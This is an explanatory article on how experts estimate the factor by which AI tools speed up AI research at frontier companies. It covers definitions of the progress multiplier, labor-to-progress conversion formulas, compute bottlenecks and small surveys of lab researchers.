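# Expert estimates of how much AI currently speeds up AI research

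## What the progress multiplier measures

AI companies use their own AI systems to help build the next ones, for example by writing code, launching experiments, watching training runs and charting results. The AI progress multiplier is how many times faster a company's AI software improves with this help than it would without it. A multiplier of 2x means the company makes as much software progress in one year as it would in two without the help, and 1x means the help makes no difference. Forecasters use the multiplier in models of how soon AI might take over its own development, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, includes a closely related measure in its safety policy. There is no direct measurement of the multiplier, and most figures for it are estimates by company researchers, engineers and forecasters.

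Experts disagree widely, even when they are close to the same work. At the start of April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that AI was speeding up AI progress as a whole by 1.15x to 1.2x, and engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic by 1.6x. Anthropic's staff had just given a median estimate of 4x for their own output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, thinks readers should discount that figure. The gap has since grown. By the autumn, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's benchmark scores were rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026).

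Some of the variation in these estimates reflects real disagreement about how useful the tools are, but a good deal of it does not. Greenblatt's 1.2x and 1.6x describe the same companies in the same week, and he added that engineers who estimate how long their current work would take without AI might arrive at anything from 3x to 20x on the same facts.

### What goes into AI progress

The standard definition of the multiplier comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, their scenario of how AI might develop. They split research on AI software into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection means coming up with ideas, ranking them and working out what the results imply. Implementation means coding, running and monitoring the experiments. In their sketch of an ordinary month, one big training run uses most of a company's computing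 power. The rest goes to teams that each do a small training run about once a week, and between those runs individual researchers test miniature versions for bugs. The more promising ideas get bigger tests, and the best go into the main run.

AI helps with some parts of AI research more than others. Developers have found it easier to train AI for implementation, because tests can quickly show whether a program works, while nobody can quickly grade a judgment about which experiment should get the chips. Even within implementation, success varies by task. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the success rate of agents working on their own at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

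An engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for it to run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* describes two limits on research speed. A fixed stock of compute caps the number of experiments that can run at once, and training a new generation of system can take months. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that an AI able to make coding about a hundred times faster would speed up software research only about fivefold.

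AI systems also get better because companies train them with more compute, which depends little on how fast anyone works. We therefore have to separate software progress from growth in compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, through better algorithms or data. Suppose new methods cut that requirement to a third and the company also doubles its training compute. The resulting model is as capable as one trained with six times the original compute under the old methods. Researchers call this a sixfold rise in "effective compute", and overall AI progress is the growth in effective compute.

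AI assistance speeds up the software part, at least in the short run, while the chips arrive when they arrive. If software accounts for a share *s* of overall progress, then a software multiplier of *m* speeds up the whole by

*s* × *m* + (1 − *s*).

Estimates of *s* vary a lot. Greenblatt put it at perhaps 60% to 80% in April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland at about 50%, and Greenblatt's earlier post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* at 40%. Depending on the estimate, the same 2x software multiplier means a multiplier of 1.4x to 1.8x for overall progress. If *s* is 50%, AI must triple a company's software progress to double its overall progress. The blogger Linch (2026) makes the same point in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, arguing that the atomic bomb would not have come in half the time if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought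 twice as fast.

Software progress is harder to separate from compute than this arithmetic suggests, because some innovations help more in larger training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a small scale, and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. If much of what looks like software progress is of this kind, a company that could not scale up its runs would see less of it, and a multiplier at fixed compute covers less progress than the historical record implies. Because the multiplier is a ratio, someone can estimate it without knowing the absolute rate of software progress, which Epoch AI's author guesses is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

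### N weeks without AI for one week with it

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier as the number of weeks, N, that a leading AI company would need to match one week of work with its current AI tools if it had no AI newer than 2024 to speed up its software research. If N is 5, AI makes software research five times as fast. If N is 1.1, the company does in ten weeks what would otherwise take eleven.

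Most of the difficulty is in describing the company without AI tools. Compute has to stay nearly constant in both versions of the company, or its growth would hide the effect of the tools. The forecast allows total computing power and the size of the largest training run to grow by about 1%, which is enough to try out new algorithms.

The company without AI help can still use AI in what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a "static role". It may use models to generate synthetic training data or to pass on their abilities to smaller models, and it may experiment on them. It may not use them to think up, rank or implement experiments, or to improve the training process. The multiplier is meant to count AI help only where AI does the kind of work human researchers do now.

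This allowance for static uses matters more than it seems to. Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a similar quantity, and a reader pointed out that companies train reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) with a lot of help from other AIs, which generate the material and grade the results. Without that help, a company might have no way to build such models at all. Even a fairly weak AI would then seem to have more than doubled the output of AI researchers, which is plainly not what anyone meant. Greenblatt replied that he counts only help with work that employees do or typically would do. The reader answered that this could understate an AI's effect, because an AI that was mediocre at researchers' jobs but superb at mass-producing training environments might set off very rapid progress and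 still score below 2x. The reader thought this unlikely in the short term, but nobody in the exchange had a clean fix.

Changes in staffing can also distort the multiplier. If a company lays off engineers whom AI has made redundant, removing the AI would slow the smaller company much more, so the multiplier rises even though the AI is no better. An influx of chips would distort the comparison too, because AI is better placed than people to use them. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore assume that the company without AI has the staff and compute it would have had if growth had continued on its historical trend, with time for new people to settle in. They concede that these conditions are inelegant but call them the least bad solution they have found. Their multiplier therefore does not apply to any company's actual staff. A lab researcher giving an off-the-cuff estimate is unlikely to have this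 in mind.

The multiplier describes the speed of research at one moment. It doesn't account for good ideas getting scarcer, so a company that moves twice as fast for years also reaches the harder problems sooner. The multiplier also depends on the "without AI" baseline, which authors define differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude AI from after 2024. Greenblatt's earlier definition allows whatever was publicly available in January 2023, and his later one allows no AI, or only AI from 2020. A later cutoff leaves more AI help in the baseline, which makes the multiplier smaller.

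### Other quantities that go by the name of uplift

People who report an "uplift" from AI usually mean something narrower than the progress multiplier, and often they don't specify what. Greenblatt made this complaint in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He was responding to the 4x figure in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had not released to the public. Outsiders could not tell what question the staff had answered, and Greenblatt listed four possibilities.

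Serial labor acceleration is how many times faster everyone at a company would have to work to keep it exactly as productive as it is now if it lost all its AI tools. The speedup applies to meetings and thinking as well as work at a keyboard. Parallel labor acceleration is the factor by which the company would have to multiply its staff instead, with the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company. This factor is larger for the same AI tools, because additional people have to coordinate and can't all work on whatever step comes next.

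Current work acceleration is how much slower the company's work last week would have been without AI. Greenblatt's remaining candidate is the fraction of work done by AI, such as the share of lines of code it writes. Companies can easily count lines, but converting that share into any of the other quantities is hard. An AI that does 90% of the work can be worth far less than a tenfold speedup of the staff.

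All of these concern labor, and none includes time spent waiting for chips. Kwa draws finer distinctions between coding uplift (the hourly speedup at writing code), the uplift in a researcher's whole output, and the speedup of a company's research and development. He can therefore argue that Anthropic's researchers were probably more than twice as productive in mid-2026 and still accept Anthropic's April statement that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress. Others at METR disagree with his modeling.

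METR's main distinction is between speed and value. "How much faster?" is ambiguous because AI changes what people choose to work on. METR (2026) therefore considers two baskets of tasks, the old tasks a worker would do in a day before AI and the new tasks the same worker picks once AI is available. Uplift on the old tasks is the time they took before AI divided by the time they take now, and uplift on the new tasks is the same ratio for the new basket. Uplift in value is how much more the day's work is worth, and it falls between the other two. The old basket understates it by ignoring the gain from moving toward work that AI has made faster, and the new basket overstates it by including work that nobody would have attempted by hand.

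The same result appears in price indices, where calculations using the old and new shopping baskets bracket the true change in the cost of living. It holds if people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. Real workers act on how much they think AI helps, and they may also spend time on AI tools to learn them. METR notes that these factors could even reverse the order.

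### One engineer's week

A hypothetical example shows how far apart the answers can be. Before AI, an engineer spent 20 hours of a 40-hour week designing experiments and reading the results, and 20 hours writing code. AI now makes her four times as fast at code and no faster at anything else. She still divides her time evenly, so each week she does 20 hours of design and writes code that would have taken 80 hours before AI. If the value of her week is proportional to the square root of design times code, a rule METR uses in its example of an engineer who writes documents and code, then her week is now worth twice as much.

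| Quantity | What it compares in her week | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | An hour of coding with AI and one without | 4x |
| Current work acceleration (uplift on new tasks) | This week's work: 100 hours by hand, 40 with AI | 2.5x |
| Uplift on old tasks | A week's work from before AI: 40 hours then, 25 now | 1.6x |
| Value uplift | What her week is worth now and before | 2x |
| Serial labor acceleration | Her speed without AI that would match her output now | 2x |
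| Parallel labor acceleration | Copies of her without AI that would match it, if each doubling of staff adds 60% to output | about 2.8x |
| Fraction of work done by AI | Share of lines of code, here simply assumed | 90% |

Value uplift and serial labor acceleration agree here only because the example uses a simple rule: working twice as fast at everything doubles the value of the week. Even if all her colleagues were in her position, the company's progress multiplier would be below 2x, because their experiments would have to wait for the same chips. Greenblatt's rough formula converts a serial labor acceleration of 2x into about 1.5x for software progress and 1.3x for overall progress. The correct figure for the same engineer's week can therefore be anywhere from 1.3x to 4x, depending on the measure.

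Now suppose she spends four hours on a dashboard for her results, which would have taken 120 hours by hand and does nothing for the research. She divides the other 36 hours as before. Her week's work would now take 210 hours without AI, so her current work acceleration rises from 2.5x to more than 5x, but the value of her week drops to 1.8x that of her old week. METR calls a job that people take on only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". In a staff survey about speed, her gains would appear to have doubled.

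Asking about value rather than speed is therefore the better way to estimate the progress multiplier. METR tried this in its own survey of technical workers, but found that respondents struggled with the concept and tended to slip back into thinking about speed. Even a perfect answer would describe only one person's contribution, leaving out what a company gains from reorganizing itself around AI and any research the agents do by themselves.

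### Why the number comes from asking people

Measuring N directly would require running the same company twice, once with AI and once without, which no company can do. METR has run smaller trials that randomly assign whether a developer may use AI on a given task, but these have become harder to do. By early 2026, many developers expected AI to help so much that it affected whether they took part and which tasks they included, though METR (2026) acknowledged that a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Some developers said that they now attempt different kinds of task. Others had several agents working at once, which METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists as a complication for any measure based on the time each task takes. Even a perfect trial would measure only the speedup on a set of programming tasks, which would still have to be converted into an estimate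 of company-wide progress.

One can also compare a company with its own past, as Anthropic's policy does. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires that capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that the cause is plausibly AI rather than extra compute or other inputs. The past rate is measurable, but it doesn't show how fast the company would be progressing now without AI, since progress might have slowed as ideas got scarcer or sped up as the company hired.

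After an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR's best guess was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3x to 3x, and that about 80% of the speedup came from the use of AI in research. METR reached the 80% figure by judgment, after weighing other explanations such as hiring and new data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate, and METR admits that readers have to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

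The most relevant models are often internal. METR's evidence included three models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are still consistent with a pace that has barely changed apart from one jump. He also recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Greenblatt had argued in April that carefully collected views of employees, managers and leaders are among the best evidence, especially for models that outsiders cannot try. He cared less about getting an unbiased sample than about finding staff who understand exactly which kind of uplift they are estimating.

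There is no settled way to ask experts about this speedup. In its November 2026 report, OpenAI avoided the word "faster" and asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that a team of six with agents is worth a team of ten without them, a parallel labor acceleration of roughly 1.7x. This estimate covers only coding agents and assumes that researchers know what their colleagues are worth to them.

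## Converting faster labor into faster progress

Researchers can judge how much AI speeds up their own work much better than they can judge how much it speeds up their company. Forecasters need the company's speedup, so nearly every estimate of the progress multiplier involves a conversion from labor to progress, though few people write down the one they use. Someone who reasons that progress must be about 1.3 times as fast because everyone works twice as fast has made an assumption about how much research depends on people and how much on chips, even if they couldn't say what it is.

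### Greenblatt's formula

Greenblatt did write his conversion down, in an appendix to the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's 4x figure. He starts from a simple case. If everyone at a company worked X times as fast and the company had X times as much compute for experiments, its research on AI software would go X times as fast. If labor speeds up and compute doesn't, the gain must be smaller, and his guess at its size is

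software progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Each term is a ratio to the situation without AI, and "labor" means serial labor acceleration. The formula is a Cobb-Douglas production function. With a labor exponent of 0.55, staff who work 1% faster produce about 0.55% more software progress. The exponents add up to one, so multiplying both labor and compute by X multiplies progress by X.

Greenblatt also attributes about two thirds of overall progress to software and one third to larger training runs. If labor accelerates 4x and compute is unchanged, the compute term is 1, so software progress is about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

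This calculation holds compute fixed, as the definition of the multiplier requires, but real companies keep buying chips. Kwa points out that if compute triples every year, the same formula implies that research input grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year without any help from AI. If compute grew eightfold over two years while labor acceleration reached 3.5x, software research would run about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a twofold speedup.

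Greenblatt is unsure of his constants. He finds labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and the choice matters a great deal:

| Labor exponent | Software progress from 4x labor | Overall progress from 4x labor | Labor acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52x | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.64x | 2.09x | 3.7x |

Two people who agree that a company's staff work four times as fast could therefore disagree about whether the company is making progress a third faster or twice as fast.

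### Evidence for the labor exponent

Company budgets offer one way to check the exponent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard economic result that if a company spends its money well, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. Suppose staff take a third of the budget, so hiring 1% more of them costs a third of 1% of the budget. If the last dollar buys the same amount of research wherever the company spends it, and a 1% larger budget buys 1% more research, then 1% more staff must produce a third of 1% more research. If a company misjudges the value of chips and people, its spending shares will give the wrong exponents, but they will still reflect what it believes that value to be.

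A 2024 Epoch AI study estimated that researchers' pay made up roughly one third of the cost of training models. Using one third as the exponent on labor, 4x labor gives 1.59x progress in software and 1.39x overall, and doubling overall progress takes nearly 16x labor. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 is higher, but it applies to making researchers faster, which adds more than increasing their number by the same factor. If each doubling of staff adds 60% to their combined output, an exponent of 0.55 on speed is equivalent to about 0.37 on headcount, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring labor differently. The spending figure is also an unreliable guide to 2026, since companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running their own AI agents.

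OpenAI's trade-off questions give a second rough check. The median sacrifices were 30% of a team's compute and 40% of its headcount. If these are equally painful and the exponents add up to one, the exponent on headcount is about 0.41. This is close to the earlier estimate, but two medians from separate questions are weak evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest the more direct method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Greenblatt's formula gives about 1.46x, 1.37x and 2x for these three cases, if staff are twice as fast rather than twice as numerous. Companies could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, but the experiment would be expensive.

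### What a doubling would take

Experts differ several-fold on how much labor must speed up to double the pace of AI progress, the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. If two thirds of progress comes from software, software progress must be 2.5 times as fast to double the total, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. With Greenblatt's exponent, that requires labor to be about 5.3 times as fast. Greenblatt says the model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, requires about 8x.

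Anthropic's figure is far higher. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the source of the 4x, estimates that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or something like 40x.

Each requirement implies a labor exponent, which comes from solving labor^*a* = 2.5 for *a*:

| Source of the requirement | Labor acceleration for a doubling | Implied labor exponent | Overall progress from 4x labor |
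|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | about 5.3x | 0.55 | 1.75x |
| AI Futures model, by Greenblatt's account | about 8x | 0.44 | 1.56x |
| Anthropic, taken literally | about 40x | 0.25 | 1.27x |

The gap between 5.3x and 8x may come mostly from different assumptions about software's share of progress, rather than about labor. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's software share of about half, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives a requirement of 7.4x. He describes his formula as a simplified version of the AI Futures model with somewhat different constants.

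A narrower definition of progress can also lower the labor speedup needed to reach Anthropic's threshold. Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponent and concludes that Anthropic would reach the threshold at 3.5x labor, because he counts only the speed of research and development and leaves out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. His estimate of 2.83x labor, based on the growth in Anthropic's code output, gives a 1.77x speedup by that measure and about 1.5x for overall progress. It is unclear which measure Anthropic means, because the card describes the threshold both as doubling the pace of AI progress and, roughly, as compressing two years of "AI R&D progress" into one.

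The 40x figure is harder to explain. At that speed, staff would do a year's work in about nine days, and Greenblatt is very skeptical that this would only double progress. His formula gives 7.6x faster progress for software and 5.4x overall. He suggests that Anthropic may instead have meant its survey score, and that it expects progress to double when the score reaches 40. If the survey answers mostly reflect a general impression of how useful the model is, a score of 40 need not mean that anyone works 40 times as fast. Suppose a score of 40 corresponds to a true labor acceleration of 5.3x, and a constant exponent relates the score to the true value. A score of 4 then corresponds to about 1.9x, which is much closer than 4x to Greenblatt's own guess of 1.55x for Anthropic.

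The card supports both readings. Anthropic warns that uplift "on individual tasks" does not translate one-for-one into faster research, which suggests it did not treat 4x as the speedup across all its staff's work. It also says it combined the observed uplift with its best estimates of the elasticity of progress to researcher output, which sounds like using 4x directly in a formula such as Greenblatt's, with a much lower exponent. Anthropic did not publish the elasticity. If it is about 0.25, the company thinks labor matters much less to progress than most outside forecasters do, and Greenblatt is right to ask it to publish its model or let a third party review it.

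Diminishing returns, which Greenblatt's formula leaves out, could explain part of the gap. They are one reason Anthropic expects that doubling progress would take far more than doubling headcount or individual output. If returns do diminish, a company that has to fit two years of progress into one would need more labor than the formula implies.

### The limit that compute sets

A more basic objection is to the Cobb-Douglas form itself, in which enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute, so progress has no upper limit. Skeptics argue that machine learning is an experimental science, so a fixed stock of chips limits progress however fast staff design and code experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper from October, still lists limited compute among the possible bottlenecks to AI progress.

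Economists model this with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With equal weights on labor and compute, it is

software progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, with exponents of 0.5. When ρ is negative, labor^ρ approaches zero as labor grows, and with compute fixed at 1, progress can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses an example from Epoch AI, a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were like manufacturing, even unlimited research labor could make software progress only about six times as fast. Economic estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives limits from under 2x to about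 100x.

Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the CES function to see how far the companies shifted between staff and chips as their relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

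Arguments from first principles mostly favor a high limit on how much extra labor can speed up progress. Forethought finds a maximum below 10x implausible, since an abundance of able researchers could run smaller experiments, design better ones, stop failing ones early and optimize every part of the system. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing machine factory. Software progress also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask readers to imagine a company with today's compute but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make far less progress should expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make far more. A skeptic can still answer that today's companies happen to be near the point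 where extra labor stops helping, which would be quite a coincidence but is possible.

For estimates about the present, ρ matters less than this argument might suggest. Forethought expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0 and says that predictions within this range differ little until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. This is generous, because a thousandfold increase already gives 32x at zero and 10x at −0.2. But the speedups in the surveys are nowhere near a thousandfold. With compute fixed and equal weights, the CES formula gives:

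| ρ | Software progress from 4x labor | Software progress from 40x labor | Limit on software progress | Labor needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0x | 6.3x | none | 6.3x |
| −0.2 | 1.9x | 4.5x | 32x | 7.7x |
| −0.4 | 1.8x | 3.4x | 5.7x | 11x |
| −1 | 1.6x | 1.95x | 2x | impossible |

At 4x labor, moving from no bottleneck to the manufacturing estimate lowers software progress from 2.0x to 1.8x and overall progress from 1.67x to 1.55x. Lowering the labor exponent from 0.7 to 0.3 reduces overall progress from 2.09x to 1.34x. The exponent therefore matters much more than the limit set by the bottleneck for converting current survey answers, except when ρ is near −1, where 4x labor already achieves most of the available gain.

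Some of Forethought's other objections to the economic estimates matter less for the present. It notes that economists measured ρ while the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, so the values are unreliable across many orders of magnitude. A labor acceleration of 2x or 4x, however, is close to the measured range. Forethought also notes that inputs replace each other more easily in the long run, once producers have reorganized. AI companies in 2026 have had coding agents for only a year or two, so the less favorable short-run values may apply for now.

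The limit matters more for the dispute over doubling, because the labor needed rises quickly as substitution gets harder. It is also another possible explanation of Anthropic's 40x. With equal weights, a ρ of about −0.67 gives the same 40x requirement without a labor exponent as low as 0.25. On those assumptions, 4x labor would speed up overall progress by about 1.47x, compared with 1.27x under the low exponent, and no amount of extra labor could speed up software progress by more than 2.8x.

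## Interviews and small surveys of lab researchers

The early multipliers in AI 2027 are based on answers from five people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, while preparing the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who worked or had worked as researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of the form was about how much human researchers differ in ability. One optional question read: "What is the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance?" Respondents were meant to answer for their whole company, compared with a company that had no AI from after 2022.

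The five answers were 1.05x to 1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x. Most were from November 2024. The lowest was the most recent and came from someone who had left frontier research.

The result is also reported as a survey of four frontier researchers with a median of 1.15x, which doesn't quite match the list. Lifland at first described four researchers who put the speedup at 1.1x to 1.2x, and separately mentioned that he had just talked to another who said 2x, so the 2x was probably added to the list later. Without it the median is 1.175x, which someone may have rounded down. No four of the five answers have a median of exactly 1.15x. The discrepancy is tiny, but one answer can matter in a sample this small. Adding the 2x raises the median only from 1.175x to 1.2x, but it raises the mean from 1.18x to about 1.35x.

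### From 1.2x to 1.05x

A panel beside the text of AI 2027 gives the multiplier at each point in the story, including 1.05x for December 2024, 1.13x for April 2025, 1.21x for August 2025 and 1.30x for December 2025. The December 2024 figure is well below what most of the respondents had just said. A company gains about ten extra weeks of progress in a year at 1.2x and less than three at 1.05x. By early 2026, the story has AI making algorithmic progress 50% faster, which at least one reader thought was too much for the systems it describes.

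When a reader asked about the gap in the spring of 2025, Lifland gave several reasons for going below the survey, including a different baseline. The respondents had imagined a company without AI from after 2022, while the panel assumes one without AI from after 2023, so the panel's numbers should be lower. The accompanying takeoff forecast uses a 2024 cutoff, and Lifland conceded that he perhaps should have standardized the three. But he doubted that the baseline explained much, because the AI of 2023 was not very useful.

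Lifland put more weight on compute. He argued that researchers notice how much faster they work but don't discount enough for the experiments they still have to wait for. Judging by what people had written elsewhere on the form, at least two respondents had not understood the difference between speeding up labor and speeding up progress, and nobody had talked the question through with them. Lifland also gave weight to the forecasters' own views because they had thought about the multiplier for longer than the respondents, although he granted that the respondents had the advantage of doing frontier research.

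He couldn't say exactly how 1.2x had become 1.05x. He guessed that the forecasters had arrived at the panel's numbers mostly independently and used the survey as a loose check. He also stressed that these early figures were rough guesses that nobody had spent much time on.

Greenblatt's conversion formula gives some idea of how large the discount is. Suppose every respondent reported a pure labor speedup, with no allowance for compute. A 1.2x labor speedup then gives 1.11x software progress with a labor exponent of 0.55, and 1.06x with an exponent of one third. Reaching 1.05x takes an exponent of about 0.27. The compute argument therefore explains the whole discount only if every respondent made the mistake Lifland spotted in at least two people and labor matters less to research than most forecasters think. The baseline and the forecasters' own judgment have to account for the rest.

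The reader had a similar worry that discounting the answers would correct for compute twice if some respondents had already allowed for it. The reader also asked whether the forecasters had settled on the correction before seeing the answers, and whether they could write a question that needed no correction. Cutting a 20% speedup to 5% after the fact might hide a real signal. Lifland replied that he would adjust less if respondents explained how they got from labor to progress and he counted only those whose reasoning showed that they understood the difference. Asking for this explanation would have been an easy improvement to the form, and the reader added a similar prompt to a copy made for a possible rerun.

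Lifland also predicted in advance that people outside the frontier companies would report larger speedups, because their work needs less compute and sometimes less expertise, and more often starts from scratch. He said he would give by far the most weight to frontier researchers.

### The case for 2x in early 2025

The exchange had begun with the reader's claim that AI 2027 strongly underestimated the current speedup, and that the true figure was probably around 2x and might be higher. The reader offered four pieces of evidence:

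- Someone at a leading lab thought AI help with research engineering was the obvious explanation for a recent change in METR's time-horizon trend. The trend tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and its doubling time had shortened from about seven months to about four.
- A researcher with a background in physics said that her output was often two to ten times higher, and that she now took on many projects she would have skipped if she had to do everything by hand.
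- The head of an 80-person engineering company said that the latest models were better than his best developers at well-specified tasks, and that engineering was no longer a bottleneck.
- The reader spent a lot of time in channels where developers discussed new models, and had formed an impression from them.

Very little of this evidence is about the progress multiplier. The physicist described her own output, including work she would not otherwise have attempted, and counting such work inflates estimates of speedup. The engineering company was not a frontier lab and did not have to wait for training runs. Even if everyone at a frontier lab had matched the physicist's lower figure of 2x, Greenblatt's formula would put the multiplier at only about 1.5x.

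The time-horizon trend is better evidence because it measures the pace of AI progress, but its acceleration had another explanation. Lifland attributed it mostly to reasoning models, and perhaps also to models starting to generalize better from short tasks to long ones. The reader agreed that reasoning models fitted the timing better and adopted that explanation as the main hypothesis. Another participant pointed out that if reasoning models had caused the faster trend and the gains from training them ran out, the doubling time could return to seven months without anyone having been wrong about the speedup from AI assistance.

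Others in the discussion, a thread from early March 2025 about how much AI was helping developers, questioned the anecdotes. Most participants had reported much smaller gains or doubted that anyone was getting large ones. One skeptic said that heads of venture-funded software companies have a strong incentive to pass on good news about AI, because they may be talking to their boards or to future investors. Another said that people sometimes became ten times more productive by changing their workflow long before AI, so there would be some reports of this size anyway. The reader answered that another head of a large team had recently let 30 developers go because they were too slow to adopt AI. The skeptic asked how he could tell that this was why they were slow.

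The reader also offered a token bet, perhaps $100 at even odds, that a rerun of the survey would give a significantly higher average. Lifland asked whether this meant a median of at least 1.33x instead of 1.2x, said that sounded about right, and saw no need to bet against it. He was agreeing about what lab researchers would say in a new survey, and he thought the old one had overestimated the multiplier. So his reply was not, as the reader took it, an admission that AI was about seven months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

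By the end, the reader no longer mainly expected a 2x speedup, but offered to bet at one to four that the real figure was above 1.5x. Lifland did not plan to rerun the survey himself and hoped somebody else would. The forecasters later checked AI 2027's predictions in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and found that, overall, reality was moving at about 70% to 90% of the pace they had predicted.

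### How much five answers can pin down

If the five respondents had been a random sample of all frontier researchers, each would have had an even chance of answering above or below the median of the whole group. That median would lie outside the range of the five answers only if all five fell on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 6%. A random sample of five would therefore give about 94% confidence that the typical lab researcher would have answered between 1.05x and 2x. With four respondents, the confidence would fall to 87.5%.

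That range includes both sides of the dispute. The sample doesn't even clearly rule out that half of all lab researchers thought AI had already doubled software progress, since a random group of five would then include at most one of them about 19% of the time. It can't support a choice between 1.05x and 1.2x.

The sample was also not random. The respondents were friends of two forecasters who expected AI to automate AI research within a few years. These friends may have shared that outlook, which would push their answers up, or been unusually careful, which could push them down. A larger sample would not correct a misunderstanding that many respondents share. If most researchers give their labor speedup when asked for the multiplier, a survey of 500 would yield a very precise estimate of the labor speedup rather than the multiplier.

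Interviewing a handful of acquaintances can still be useful for finding such misunderstandings, because the interviewer can ask how a person arrived at 1.3x and whether it includes the wait for chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland only compared answers on the same form, but they still found at least two people who had mixed up the quantities. Greenblatt's preference for informed staff over an unbiased sample makes sense for the same reason. But the answers go out of date quickly. Most of these were about five months old when the reader called them stale.

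### Asking about an imaginary workforce

Researchers have asked lab staff much more detailed questions about hypothetical companies than about the companies they work for. The answers are weak evidence about the present, but we can check them by comparing several estimates from the same person, which isn't possible with the single question about the current multiplier.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each to imagine that 30 digital copies had replaced every person at the company. In this scenario, the copies had the same skills as the person they replaced and thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much cognitive labor. Compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on additional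 chips.

The interviewers first asked about a large project the researcher had worked on, and how long it would have taken in this world. They then asked how quickly the company would make 3, 10 or 30 years of normal progress. Finally, they asked about possible ways around a shortage of compute: experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments wherever possible, and better allocation of chips and people. The table gives the answers as speedups, with the last four multiplied together for the researchers who put a number on each.

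| Researcher | One past project | Overall pace of AI progress | Four savings multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x over 3 years' worth, 2x to 2.5x over 10, 3x over 30 | 1.9x |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x over 5 years' worth | incomplete |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly far more | 20x over 60 years' worth | 400x to 20,000x |
| 4 | 10x | 10x over 3 years' worth, 2.5x to 3.3x over 10 | incomplete |
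| 5 | no estimate | 3x over 3 years' worth, 5x to 10x over 10 | 1.4x to 1.5x |

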